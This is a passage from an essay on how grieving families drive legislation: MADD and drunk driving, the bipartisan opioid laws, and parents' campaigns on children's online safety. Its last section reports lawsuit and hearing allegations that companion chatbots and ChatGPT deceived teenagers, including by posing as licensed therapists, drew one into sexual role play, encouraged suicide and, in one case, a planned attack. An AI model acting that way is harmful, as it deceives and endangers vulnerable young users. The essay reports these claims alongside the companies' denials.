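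Accounts differ on how central this work was. The sociologist Craig Reinarman, whom Low quotes, thought local chapters concentrated on victims while the national office sought publicity. The officers Weed studied ranked public awareness and youth education above helping victims or working on court cases. But victim support seems to have sustained leaders' effort. Dorius and McCarthy (2011), in *Understanding Activist Leadership Effort in the Movement Opposing Drinking and Driving*, found that it predicted local leaders' weekly hours better than their personal characteristics did, though the most committed leaders may simply have taken on more families.

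Helping families also gave MADD influence over the news. Its representative, Millie Webb, attended the Nashville trial every day, supported the families and told journalists when relatives might be willing to talk. At the time, Low saw her as an ordinary source. After the verdict, Low and the reporter on the story wept in the empty corridor. Low later analysed national coverage from 1969 to 1990 and found much more reporting on drunk driving after MADD appeared, although journalists only partly adopted its vocabulary and viewpoint.

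In meetings with legislators, MADD divides the work between victims and staff. Romig (2024) interviewed Stephanie Manning, MADD's chief lobbyist, for *Lots of things happened when mothers came together*. Manning tells victims that they need only share their story and can leave data and policy to others. The policy team then explains what the member of Congress could do. Manning says it is very hard for a politician to sit across from a constituent whose child is never coming back. She also acknowledges that the method asks people to relive the worst event of their lives again and again.

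### Reinarman's argument

Reinarman's 1988 article on MADD, summarised in The Communication Initiative's *Social Construction of an Alcohol Problem*, is the main challenge to the idea that grieving mothers changed the law by themselves. Reinarman argued that a movement's claim to have found a social problem succeeds only if the people making the claim are credible and the times suit it.

MADD's credibility was "impeccable", in the summary's word. Few victims inspire as much sympathy as a mother whose child has died, and no group could decently oppose her, so supporting MADD was safe for politicians. But drunk drivers had killed children for decades without producing a movement of this size. Reinarman concluded that "compelling troubles or substantial human suffering may be necessary but not sufficient" for a successful movement.

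Reinarman thought MADD succeeded partly because its message suited the Reagan years. MADD blamed deaths on the irresponsible individual, the "killer drunk", and asked the courts to punish him. The administration's campaign against drugs, with Nancy Reagan's slogan "Just Say No", also treated a social problem as a matter of personal choice. MADD's message let broadcasters show dramatic and tragic stories without offending the brewers who bought their advertising. It also suited the alcohol industry, because if a minority of reckless drinkers were to blame, there was no need to restrict the sale or promotion of alcohol. Reinarman complained that MADD's success crowded out discussion of other ways to deal with drunk driving.

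Records from the period support much of this. A New York Times article of January 1985, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *American Association of Advertising Agencies* (1984) file, reported that broadcasters earned more than $700 million a year from beer and wine advertising, which supplied 12% of all radio advertising revenue. Facing calls for a ban on these ads, they planned a huge campaign of public service messages about alcohol, with MADD's cooperation. In another document in the library, three advertising associations boasted of their work against drunk driving and then declared that they "adamantly oppose" a ban. Anheuser-Busch, the brewer of Budweiser, formed an alliance with MADD in 1983 to promote responsible drinking, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)*. It also gave $1.8 million to Students Against Driving Drunk between 1982 and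 1989, Education Week (1993) reported.

Reinarman's argument goes too far in two places. Lightner's first successes came before the Reagan era or outside it, with a Democratic governor and a Democratic congressman, so blaming the driver evidently appealed to both parties. MADD's aims also did not always suit the alcohol industry. Its early goals included a higher drinking age and limits on cut-price drinks, according to Brown and Russell's *MADD and Traffic Safety*. The industry "vehemently opposed" the higher drinking age, Lerner writes in *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving*, but it lost. Reinarman's account is better at explaining why MADD grew so fast with so little resistance than why it could win when it did meet resistance.

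### Two other groups

The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a health advocacy group in Washington, worked on alcohol in the same years and blamed the industry. Through Project SMART (Stop Marketing Alcohol on Radio and Television), it asked Congress either to ban broadcast advertising of beer and wine or to require equal time for health warnings. The National Parent-Teacher Association, with 4.5 million members, joined the campaign, as did Baptist and Mormon churches. By January 1985 the campaign had more than 600,000 signatures.

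The campaign against alcohol advertising achieved very little. *Advertising of Alcoholic Beverages* (Mulock, 1985), a report for Congress, noted in July 1985 that no member of either house had sponsored a ban, although one had introduced an equal-time bill. The Federal Trade Commission had voted four to one to reject a petition from much the same coalition. By contrast, Mulock credited MADD and other citizens' groups with helping to persuade Congress on the drinking age in 1984.

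The two campaigns differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show that victims made the difference. An advertising ban threatened a large and well-organised business, and it might have been unconstitutional. The evidence for it was also weaker. The commission said it had "no reliable basis" for concluding that advertising significantly affects alcohol abuse. Although a drunk driver had clearly killed Cari Lightner, nobody could show that a beer commercial had, and a bereaved mother's testimony would not have supplied that evidence.

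Remove Intoxicated Drivers (RID) is a closer comparison, because it sought much the same laws as MADD and started earlier. Its founder, Doris Aiken, was a journalist in Schenectady, New York, who read in December 1977 that a drunk driver had killed two local teenagers. Aiken barely knew them. When asked whether the driver would face severe punishment, the district attorney chuckled and said, "No, we don't take away licenses or put people in jail." Aiken founded RID in 1978, and by 1983 it had 130 chapters in 30 states. In New York it won laws that restricted plea bargaining and immediately took licences from second-time offenders, and it helped remove lenient judges from office. It never took money from the alcohol industry.

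RID's founder had lost nobody to drunk driving, yet built an effective movement against it. RID did use victims, holding vigils for the dead and helping families make statements in court. But MADD became far larger and better known. NBC made a television film about Lightner's life, and MADD also had a memorable name, a direct-mail firm and friendlier relations with business. Lightner's bereavement probably helped with several of these, but nobody can say how far RID would have got with the same money and publicity.

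### How many lives

Alcohol-related road deaths fell from about 28,000 in 1980 to 16,189 in 1997, according to the Office for Victims of Crime. Cars also became safer and more people wore seat belts, so some of the fall would have happened anyway.

Alcohol played a part in 57% of road deaths in 1982, when 25,165 people died in alcohol-related crashes, and in 38.6% in 1997. These figures imply that alcohol-related deaths fell by 36% while other road deaths rose from about 19,000 to about 25,800. Seat belts and airbags protect people in sober crashes too, so they cannot explain why only alcohol-related deaths fell, and something specific to drinking and driving must have changed. The percentages are estimates, because most states did not test every driver in a fatal crash, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

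MADD is only one possible cause of the decline in drunk driving. James Fell, a federal traffic safety official who later joined MADD's board, listed six causes: greater public awareness, tougher and better-enforced laws, the higher drinking age, alternatives to driving after drinking, fewer young drivers and lower alcohol consumption per person. MADD contributed to the first four, but not to the drop in the number of young drivers. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving* explains that the causes are hard to separate because states often passed several laws at once and publicity crossed state lines.

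The best evidence for MADD's own contribution comes from California. Patrice Rogers and Steve Schoenig, working for the motor vehicle department, studied crashes before and after the state's 1982 reforms and estimated the effect of MADD's founding separately. They found that it had a larger effect than the new laws, and attributed most of the improvement to publicity and social change that began before the laws took effect. But their estimate of MADD's effect also includes the effects of anything else that changed in California at about the same time, such as the recessions of the early 1980s, when people drove less.

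Brown, who reports this study with Russell, was MADD's president and so had a stake in its result. But they recall that two sociologists predicted in 1983 that MADD would win only symbolic victories, and that young people and problem drinkers would be especially hard to influence. Those two groups were the first to change dramatically. MADD probably saved thousands of lives, partly through laws and partly by making drunk driving shameful, but any precise share of the decline would be a guess. The effect has not kept growing. Manning said in 2024 that drunk drivers were killing more than 13,000 people a year, a third more than in 2019, even though MADD's laws were still in force.

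### The founder against her organisation

Lightner lost control of MADD in October 1985. According to D Magazine, the board had refused her a $10,000 bonus and wanted more than one person to run what had become a $2.7 million operation. A Better Business Bureau report had also alleged that 70% of the budget went on fund-raising and management. The board made her a consultant and replaced her with Norma Phillips, whose son had died in a drunk-driving crash. Nine years later MADD had three million members, although its Texas director had predicted that it would "fade into the woodwork".

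By then Lightner was working against one of MADD's main goals, which was to get states to lower the legal limit for drivers from 0.10% alcohol in the blood to 0.08%. In late 1993 she joined a firm that represented restaurants serving alcohol, and agreed to lobby state legislatures against the lower limit. She argued that repeat offenders like the man who killed her daughter were the real danger, and that police should not spend time on people slightly over the limit. The Los Angeles Times' *The Company She Keeps* (1994) reported that newspapers ran headlines such as "MADD Founder Switches Sides". Brown, then MADD's president, declined to criticise her, saying that America could only be grateful and that the two sides simply disagreed about the limit.

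The press was much less gentle, and Lightner later said its treatment of her was why the job did not last. In Arlington Magazine's *An Impaired Motorist, a Child Lost and a Mother’s Fight*, she also says she wishes she had never started MADD, because it took her away from her surviving children. Her loss had protected her from attack while she asked for stricter laws, but it protected her much less in 1994, when she worked for businesses that sold alcohol.

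In 2002 Lightner went further and told The Washington Times that MADD had become "neo-prohibitionist" (Challenging Dogma, 2008). The American Beverage Institute, the restaurant trade group she had worked for, made the same charge. When MADD supported devices that detect alcohol in a driver, the institute said the aim was to "demonize any drinking prior to driving", according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *MADD Seeks Mother of All Goals*. MADD's executive director replied that the organization opposed drunk driving and wanted to help children avoid drinking before 21.

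MADD did become more hostile to the industry. In 1996 it demanded that Anheuser-Busch, its partner in 1983, withdraw commercials featuring bullfrogs because they appealed to children (Los Angeles Times, *MADD Blasts Budweiser's Bullfrog Ads*, 1996). It also began to target more drivers, and Brown said in 1994 that "no one should drive after drinking, period". But this position does not apply to adults who drink at home or take a taxi. MADD had sought a higher drinking age and limits on cheap drinks from the start, under Lightner. It is wrong to call MADD "prohibitionist" because it leaves adults free to buy alcohol, though the restaurants were right that a lower blood-alcohol limit would affect some of their ordinary customers.

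### Four conditions

The case suggests four conditions under which a victim-advocate becomes very risky to oppose. One is that the victim is innocent, as Cari was, walking to a church carnival, and Laura Lamb was, sitting in a car seat. Drunk drivers who kill only themselves also leave grieving parents, but none of MADD's first eight presidents was such a parent.

It also helps if people are willing to blame the offender. A man with several arrests who drives drunk two days after leaving jail has few defenders, and a legislator can punish him without accusing voters of wrongdoing. The 0.08% limit was harder to win support for, partly because its opponents could describe the offender as someone who had a couple of drinks with dinner.

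The remedy should put little burden on the people who decide on it. Task forces cost little, and the burden of stiffer sentences falls mainly on convicted drivers, although taxpayers do pay for the jails. MADD's most ambitious recent victory was a 2021 federal law that required regulators to mandate technology in new cars that stops a drunk person from driving. Car makers, however, would have to build that technology, and three years later the regulators had not issued the rule.

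The last condition is the absence of an organised opponent. Drunk drivers have no lobby, and neither party counted them among its supporters the way Republicans counted gun owners. When MADD faced organised opponents, it sometimes won, but slowly. Only a few states had the 0.08% limit in 1994, and President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, signed the national standard in October 2000. Millie Webb, by then MADD's president, attended the signing with her family. A driver with a blood alcohol level of exactly 0.08% had hit their car, killing her four-year-old daughter and her nephew. Manning, whose job is to win such fights, says MADD would not have had support from both parties for the 2021 law without its victims and survivors. She may well be right, but they needed hundreds of meetings over several years to get that support, whereas Lightner's first task force had needed little more than the agreement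 of a governor who had no reason to refuse.

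## How local damage gave both parties their own victims: opioids

Opioids include heroin, prescription painkillers such as OxyContin, and fentanyl, a synthetic drug much stronger than heroin. People who die of an overdose have usually taken the drug themselves, and many broke the law to get it, so their families cannot as easily claim the innocence that made MADD so hard to oppose. Cari Lightner, for example, was walking to a carnival when a drunk driver killed her. Congress still passed large opioid laws in 2016 and 2018, with fewer than ten opponents in either chamber. This was partly because the deaths happened in districts held by both parties, so Republicans and Democrats could each meet victims among their own voters.

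### Deaths in both parties' districts

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put the 2016 drug overdose death rate at 19.8 per 100,000 people. The four states with the highest rates each had one Democratic and one Republican senator.

| State | Overdose deaths per 100,000, 2016 | Republican senator | Democratic senator |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 52.0 | Shelley Moore Capito | Joe Manchin |
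| Ohio | 39.1 | Rob Portman | Sherrod Brown |
| New Hampshire | 39.0 | Kelly Ayotte | Jeanne Shaheen |
| Pennsylvania | 37.9 | Pat Toomey | Bob Casey |

In these states, two senators from opposing parties represented the same bereaved families. The House was less balanced: according to Axios' *The congressional districts with the most opioids per person* (2018), the areas with the most prescription opioids, many in the South and Appalachia, mostly had Republican members. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2018) announced a study of prescribing by congressional district and explained that the district is a useful unit because, unlike a county, it has a named representative, which brings some political accountability.

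Opioids were harming people in both parties' districts, as Nancy Pelosi, then the House Democratic leader, pointed out in July 2016 during the final debate on the Comprehensive Addiction and Recovery Act (CARA). Pelosi wanted emergency money for opioids, the Zika virus and the poisoned water supply of Flint, Michigan. Members might think of Flint as Michigan's problem and Zika as the South's, she said, but "opioids are right there in all of our communities" (*Conference Report on S. 524, Comprehensive Addiction and Recovery Act of 2016*, Congressional Record, 2016). Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, made the same point in a statement in the Congressional Record (2016): "None of our districts is immune".

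*Treatment Versus Punishment* (Kim, Morgan and Nyhan, 2021) tests whether a rise in deaths in a House district one year predicts the bills that its member introduces the next. The study matched death records to districts from 1983 to 2016 and followed 1,243 members. It compared each member with the same member in other years, so lasting differences between members, including party, cannot produce the result.

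A large rise in a district's opioid deaths (two standard deviations) increased the chance that its member would sponsor a bill on prevention or treatment by 1.5 percentage points. Only about 1% of members sponsored such a bill in a typical year, so the chance more than doubled. Kim and colleagues found no measurable difference between Republicans and Democrats. Because sponsorship was so rare, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, but there was no sign that only one party was responding.

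The study cannot show how members learned of the deaths. Grieving parents may have come to the district office, or the local hospital may have asked for money. Press coverage does not seem to have been the main way they learned, since members responded about equally whether or not local news markets matched their district boundaries.

Widespread deaths also did not make opioids a leading national issue. The share of Americans who called drugs the country's most important problem fell from 64% in 1989 to 2% in December 2018, although far more people were dying of overdoses by then. House members introduced more drug bills during the crack cocaine scare of the 1980s and early 1990s than during the opioid years. Geography may better explain why the parties agreed about opioids than how much attention they gave the issue.

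### Families, police and politicians

Fred Upton, the Michigan Republican who opened the CARA debate, gave the national death toll and told the House that "behind every statistic is a person who was loved". Ron Kind, a Wisconsin Democrat, had spent much of the previous year holding listening sessions in his home state with affected families, police, doctors and treatment centres. One part of the bill was named after Jason Simcakoski, a veteran who died of an overdose in a Veterans Affairs hospital in Tomah, Wisconsin. That part required safer pain treatment across the veterans' health system and gave patients' families more say. Simcakoski had taken drugs that government doctors prescribed, so he was as hard to blame as the victims MADD presented.

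A legislator who votes to treat drug users instead of jailing them risks looking soft on crime. Police officers and sheriffs were useful messengers because that accusation is harder to make when the local sheriff wants the same thing. The day before the debate, about a dozen law enforcement officials discussed the epidemic at the White House. Pelosi said some were holding their own fundraisers to help people with addictions. Kind, a former special prosecutor, told the House that a purely criminal response would lose the battle.

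Some of the advocates were politicians who had lost relatives to addiction. Carly Fiorina, a Republican candidate for president, said in a televised debate in 2015 that she and her husband had buried a child because of drug addiction. David Trone, a Maryland Democrat whose nephew died of a fentanyl overdose, entered Congress in 2019 and made addiction his main cause. People in recovery also worked with the other party. Patrick Kennedy, a former Democratic congressman who has spoken openly about his addiction, served on President Donald Trump's opioid commission in 2017 under its Republican chairman, Chris Christie.

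These messengers also had an opponent whom both parties could attack, since state attorneys general from each were suing the drug makers.

### Three laws

CARA set up federal grants for treatment, prevention and policing, and widened access to medicines that reverse overdoses. Portman of Ohio and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced the main bill. Conlon's *Senate Passes the Opioid Bill Almost Unanimously* (2016), ProPublica's *House Vote 193* and *House Vote 198*, and LegiScan's *Roll Call* list the recorded votes by party.

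| Vote on CARA, 2016 | Republicans for–against | Democrats for–against |
|---|---|---|
| Senate passage, March | 50–1 | 43–0 |
| House passage, May | 228–4 | 172–1 |
| House motion instructing its negotiators | 3–236 | 179–0 |
| Senate approval of the final bill, July | 46–2 | 44–0 |

The House approved the final bill by 407 to 5, according to House Democratic Cloakroom's *Friday, July 8, 2016* (2016).

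The third row of the table shows that, five roll calls after passing the bill almost unanimously, the House split along party lines over what its negotiators should seek from the Senate. Money was the main dispute that summer. CARA only authorised spending, so Congress still had to provide the money in separate bills. Democrats wanted about $920 million in new funding, according to the Child Welfare League of America. Republicans replied that the ordinary budget process was already supplying hundreds of millions. Pelosi objected that this money came out of other health programmes. She had planned to oppose the bill, then decided to let it through and keep pressing for funds. The victims' stories had helped both parties agree that the government should act, but they still disagreed about how much it should spend.

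Two years later the SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act expanded treatment further and tightened checks on drugs arriving by mail. It passed the House by 393 to 8 and the Senate by 98 to 1. One part of it, Jessie's Law, began with a single family. Jessica Grubb of West Virginia was recovering from an opioid addiction when she had surgery. The hospital staff knew her history, but the doctor who discharged her did not, and prescribed opioids. She died the next day. Her parents campaigned for a rule to make a patient's addiction history visible in medical records, if the patient agrees, and both of their senators, Manchin and Capito, sponsored it. Like Candace Lightner's early demands, the request cost almost nothing and addressed the exact failure that had preceded the death.

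The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 permanently put chemical variants of fentanyl into the government's most restricted category of drugs, with mandatory minimum sentences for trafficking in them. Anne Fundner, whose fifteen-year-old son had died after taking fentanyl, spoke at the 2024 Republican convention, and bereaved parents stood beside Trump when he signed the law in July 2025. The Senate passed it by 84 to 16 and the House by 321 to 104. In the House's first vote, in February 2025, 98 Democrats voted for it and 107 against, so that vote was not bipartisan in the strict sense of having a majority of each party in favour.

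### Would Congress have been as kind to other victims?

Many critics say Congress offered treatment because it pictured opioid users as white. Congress had responded with prison sentences to crack cocaine, a drug the public associated with Black city neighbourhoods. *Racial Bias in the US Opioid Epidemic* describes a 1986 law that treated dealing in crack as harshly as dealing in 100 times as much powder cocaine. Under a 1988 law, possessing five grams of crack brought at least five years in prison, while the same amount of powder brought at most one. Kim and colleagues quote the 1992 Republican platform, in which the party said drug users "must face punishment". In its 2016 platform, the party lamented the damage opioids had done to communities, especially rural ones, and urged Congress to finish CARA.

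*The Political Effects of Opioid Addiction Frames*, by Raychaudhuri, Mendelberg and McDonough, summarises a 2016 study of news coverage by the sociologist Julie Netherland and the psychiatrist Helena Hansen. According to this summary, journalists described white people's misuse of prescription opioids as "a tragic waste of human potential" and more often presented heroin as a crime typical of urban minorities. The paper also cites a study of Pennsylvania newspapers in which the share of opioid users shown as white rose from 44% in 1988 to 94% in 2014. White Americans accounted for 72% of opioid deaths in 2019, compared with 64% of the adult population, but the coverage exaggerated the difference.

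Legislators seem to have made the same distinction. In the data that Kim and colleagues analysed, members sponsored more treatment bills after white constituents died from drugs, but no more, and possibly fewer, after Black constituents did. The racial difference was no longer clear when members only had to add their names to someone else's bill. Local deaths did not predict sponsorship of bills to punish drug users, whatever the victims' race.

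Race is still hard to separate from the other changes between the two epidemics. By the 2010s Americans had become less enthusiastic about prison, and many opioid addictions had begun with a doctor's prescription. Experiments can separate some of these factors.

Raychaudhuri and colleagues gave 1,517 white adults either a realistic news article about Mike, a man addicted to opioids, or no article. Mike was described as either white and living in a rural town or Black and living in an inner city. In the sympathetic version, he had become addicted through a legal prescription, and drug companies were to blame. In the unsympathetic version, careless patients were to blame. Compared with no article, the sympathetic version raised support for treatment over arrest by 21 percentage points when Mike was white and by 13 when he was Black. The unsympathetic version did not change that support.

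This design avoids a weakness of the experiments on bills named after victims, in which the comparison group read no story. Both versions of Mike's story opened with statistics about opioids and described one man, but the sympathetic version still did better, by 18 points for the white Mike and 8 for the Black one. Because that version changed several things at once, it is unclear whether the prescription mattered more than the drug companies' guilt. The stories had less effect on readers' willingness to pay higher taxes for treatment. The story about the white Mike did not significantly increase it, and the one about the Black Mike raised it by only 5 points.

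de Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson (2022), in *How the Identity of Substance Users Shapes Public Opinion on Opioid Policy*, gave 3,112 adults of all races an article about one drug user and varied the person's race, sex and home. Across the whole sample, none of these changed support for treatment. Race mattered once the researchers compared readers with the person they read about. Black readers were 4 points more supportive of treatment spending when the user was Black, and white readers 2 points less. Black readers were also 7 points less willing to fund arrests when the user was Black. These are small effects, and the study had too few Black participants to measure theirs precisely.

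Whether an opioid user lived on a farm, in a suburb or in a city centre made no detectable difference to readers, even those from the same sort of place. That weakens the popular idea that rural victims won sympathy because they were rural. De Benedictis-Kessner suggested in an interview that Americans often hear "rural" and think "white" (Grossmann 2024, *How race makes us less punitive on opioid policy*). People blamed a user 5 to 10 points less when the addiction had started with a legal prescription instead of heroin. He called the prescription story "a really effective villain", though many users never had a prescription.

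The whiteness of the victims probably helped opioid families, but it was only part of the explanation, because a sympathetic account of a Black user also moved white readers a good deal. Neither experiment can measure the effect of reading such stories for ten years, during which newspapers mostly chose to write about white people.

### Support stops near home

Methadone, one of the most effective treatments for opioid addiction, can require daily clinic visits for the first three months, so patients need a clinic nearby. In an earlier paper, *Concentrated Burdens* (2019), de Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson asked a national sample whether they would support a new methadone clinic and varied its distance from their homes. They reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that support was 15 points lower when the clinic was a quarter of a mile away than when it was two miles away. The drop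 was the same among Democrats and Republicans, although Democrats were more supportive overall.

Opposition to having a clinic nearby was thus as bipartisan as legislators' votes for treatment had been. Overdose deaths were spread across the country, but a clinic has to go on a particular street, where residents can organise against it. Filter's *Would You Want to Live Next to a Clinic?* describes a press conference in Harlem in August 2018 at which local politicians celebrated stopping a clinic. A neighbourhood group had gathered a hundred people at two days' notice for a meeting with the operator. Similar disputes now surround data centres.

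Not all of this resistance is prejudice. De Benedictis-Kessner lives in a part of Boston with so many clinics and shelters that people call one stretch "Methadone Mile", and his neighbours want other districts to take some of them. He advises telling residents that a clinic's patients resemble them. That might work on one street, but it would leave Black patients in white areas worse off, as he partly concedes when he calls it "using race as a tool".

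Most people in the 2019 study supported paying for treatment through redistribution, and fewer supported a tax based on each community's overdose rate. Lower-income Republicans, who had more to gain from redistribution, were closer to Democrats on this than other Republicans were, and self-interest reduced the gap between the parties by more than half.

### Bereaved families on both sides

MADD's members mostly agreed on punishing drunk drivers and keeping them off the road. Families who have lost someone to opioids have no such agreement, partly because the person who sold the fatal dose was often a drug user too, and sometimes a friend of the person who died.

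Matt Capelouto's daughter Alexandra, a college student, died at the family's home in California in 2019 after taking a pill that contained fentanyl. He campaigned for Alexandra's Law, which would have courts warn convicted dealers that they could be charged with murder if a later customer died. State legislators repeatedly refused to pass it, but voters approved a version in 2024 as part of a larger ballot measure. Denise Cullen, whose son died of an overdose in 2008, co-founded Broken No More, a group of bereaved families that opposes prosecuting overdose deaths as homicides. Its members argue that fear of a homicide charge can stop people from calling an ambulance for a friend who has overdosed. Legislators on either side can find a bereaved parent who sincerely supports their position.

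States have often adopted both approaches at once. *Two steps forward, one step back*, a 2017 review, found that nearly every state had made naloxone, the overdose antidote, easier to get, and 36 had laws protecting people who call for help. It also recorded harsher fentanyl penalties and more prosecutions for "drug-induced" homicide. It found little evidence that these tougher measures had reduced overdoses.

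Kim and colleagues left bills aimed at dealers out of their count of punitive bills, so their finding that local deaths led to treatment bills and not to punishment concerns only drug users. Their count would have excluded the HALT Fentanyl Act. A member of Congress could vote for treatment in 2016 and for mandatory sentences in 2025 out of sympathy for the same families.

Sympathy for people who died of overdoses does not reliably lead to support for harm reduction, which means keeping drug users safer while they still use drugs. Filter's *Obituaries Experiment Highlights Stigma Against Overdose Victims* describes a study in which 1,432 adults read obituaries of people whose overdoses involved fentanyl. The sociologist who ran it concluded that the public is still far from accepting harm reduction.

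### Votes and deaths in 2026

The damage also moved voters towards the Republicans. Arteaga and Barone (2025) compared communities by their cancer death rates in 1996, because OxyContin's maker had first marketed the drug where cancer patients needed pain relief. Places with more cancer, and so more exposure to the drug, later became more Republican. By the 2020 House elections, a 1996 cancer death rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a Republican vote share 4.6 points higher. *The Drug Crisis and Voting Behavior* (2025) also found Republican gains in presidential elections where overdose death rates rose.

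According to The Argument's *How the opioid crisis turned places Republican*, Arteaga and Barone think voters came to see the epidemic as a problem of crime and disorder, and to some extent of immigration. The article also reports that people close to the victims moved the other way, with Republicans among them 25% more likely to leave their party than the average Republican in their state. If both findings hold, a town's bereaved families may have drawn different political lessons from its deaths than their more numerous neighbours did.

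Overdose deaths have fallen for three years. CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) estimated 69,973 deaths in 2025, almost 14% fewer than in 2024, of which 44,564 involved opioids. The latest figure from CDC (2026), for the twelve months to March 2026, is 67,798. Andres and Bretan (2026), in *Overdose Deaths Declining*, credit the federal health department with sustaining the decline. But PBS (2026) reported that the Trump administration has also been cutting programmes meant to prevent overdoses. One critic, Kimberly Douglas of Black Moms Against Overdose, said the test strips that the government will no longer fund are essential, according to Ground News' *Fatal drug overdoses fall for third straight year* (2026).

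The decline in overdose deaths is uneven. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, counted 430 counties where reported deaths rose in the year to March. In 2025 deaths fell by a quarter or more in states as different as Alabama and Vermont. They rose most in New Mexico, Arizona and Colorado, by at least 10% in each. In 2016 the four worst-hit states each had one Democratic and one Republican senator. All six senators from the three states with the largest increases in 2025 are Democrats, although Arizona and Colorado also send Republicans to the House.

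## How parents' testimony becomes votes, and where it stalls: children online

Children use social media and chatbots in every congressional district, so parents who have lost a child to something that happened online can lobby members of either party. They share two of MADD's advantages: their children are hard to blame, and few voters feel protective of a technology company. But the companies have money and lobbyists, the laws parents want would change the companies' main products, and rules about what people see online raise free-speech problems that punishing drunk drivers did not. Both parties have supported the parents' bills by wide margins, but the best known, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), was still not law in October 2026, four years after senators introduced it.

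### The parents behind KOSA

Maurine Molak's son David died by suicide in 2016, aged 16, after bullies targeted him on Instagram. In *Kids online safety act parent advocates* (2024), Molak says Instagram did not respond even when David's friends reported the harassment. Within two years she had helped persuade Texas to pass David's Law, which lets schools investigate off-campus cyberbullying. Congress took longer, and Molak, who co-founded a group of bereaved parents called Parents SOS, has flown to Washington more than 20 times, according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*.

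KOSA's central provision is a duty of care. Platforms would have to take reasonable care that their design features don't cause foreseeable harm to minors, and could face legal action if they failed to.

On 31 January 2024 the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned the heads of Meta, TikTok, Snap, X and Discord while parents in the audience held up photographs of their dead children. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, pressed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to apologise to them. Zuckerberg stood, turned to the parents and said he was sorry for what they had been through. That July the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), together with a children's privacy bill, by 91 to 3. Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee and Democrat Ron Wyden voted against.

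The Senate's bill then died in the House, where leaders never scheduled a vote on it, so no member had to go on record against the parents. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, said he wanted to be sure that a duty of care would not "open the door for violations of free speech".

### Three families and their lawsuits

By then a second group of parents had begun to blame chatbots. Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, lost her son Sewell Setzer III to suicide in 2024, when he was 14. He had spent months talking to companion chatbots, AI programs built for friendship or romance, on Character.AI. Garcia alleges that the chatbots drew him into sexual role play and falsely claimed to be licensed psychotherapists. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she says, the chatbot never told him to seek help from a human. She sued the company, its founders and Google, which licenses its technology.

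Matthew and Maria Raine, from California, sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025. Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework. His parents say that over several months it became his confidant and then a "suicide coach". Cynthia Montoya, from Colorado, sued Character.AI over the death of her daughter Juliana. In the NPR report *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) says that Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

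Lawyers in such cases mostly treat the chatbot as a dangerous product. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the usual claims: that the design was defective, and that the company knew of the danger but gave no warning, released the chatbot without adequate safety checks, and marketed it as suitable for children. This approach also helps families avoid Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. A chatbot's messages come from the company's own software, unlike the Instagram messages that hurt David Molak, which another person wrote.

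The companies deny responsibility. Character.AI argued in Garcia's case that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots produce, but the judge rejected this at an early stage. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, OpenAI said that it had not caused Adam's death, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

A jury will probably never decide Garcia's case. Court filings from January 2026 show that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. New suits have followed. In early March a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggested that rulings in these cases could set standards before legislators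 do, but a settlement sets no precedent.

Unlike the campaigners against beer advertising, these parents have direct evidence. The Raines can read what ChatGPT told their son in the weeks before he died, but the chat logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A teenager who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may have had them before he started using it. The companies would make this point at a trial, but it is very awkward to make to his parents at a public hearing.

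### The hearing of September 2025

Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025, along with a mother from Texas who appeared as Jane Doe. In Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the hearing, the parents' complaints closely match the senators' proposals, much as MADD had turned each of Candace Lightner's rebuffs from the courts into a demand.

Doe said her son had become paranoid and begun to harm himself after months on Character.AI, and now lived in a treatment centre. When she sued, the company forced the case into private arbitration, citing terms that limited its liability to $100 and that her son had supposedly accepted at 15. Garcia said she could not see her son's last messages because the company called them trade secrets. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said companies would not change "until they are subject to a jury". Dick Durbin,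 the senior Democrat, described the AI LEAD Act, his bill to let people sue AI companies in federal court over harm their systems cause.

Durbin also said that when he chaired the full committee, its most conservative and most liberal members all voted the same way on protecting children online because "real people" had come to tell them about their family tragedies. An issue that had been far away, he said, "came close to home".

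Durbin sat on the committee and could see his colleagues' reactions, so his account deserves some weight. But a politician would naturally say the same thing to three grieving parents sitting in front of him. Neither party had claimed the issue as its own, and senators of both parties already disliked the companies, so the committee might have agreed without the testimony. Senators would, however, have known much less about arbitration clauses and confidential chat logs.

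Hawley had invited Zuckerberg and other executives to the hearing, but none came. Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* reports that he dared them to "take the oath and sit where these brave parents are sitting". Character.AI sent its sympathies and said it looked forward to working with legislators. Before the hearing, OpenAI announced that it was developing a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, along with technology to estimate users' ages. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* had already noted that companies were tightening their own rules, possibly to ward off federal regulation.

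### The GUARD Act and its rival

In October 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who has also worked with him on a frontier AI bill, announced the GUARD Act with Garcia and other parents. The bill would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18, require every chatbot to disclose that it isn't human, and prohibit all chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves or showing them sexual material. The rules for all chatbots matter for families like the Raines because ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, and Adam had started using it for schoolwork.

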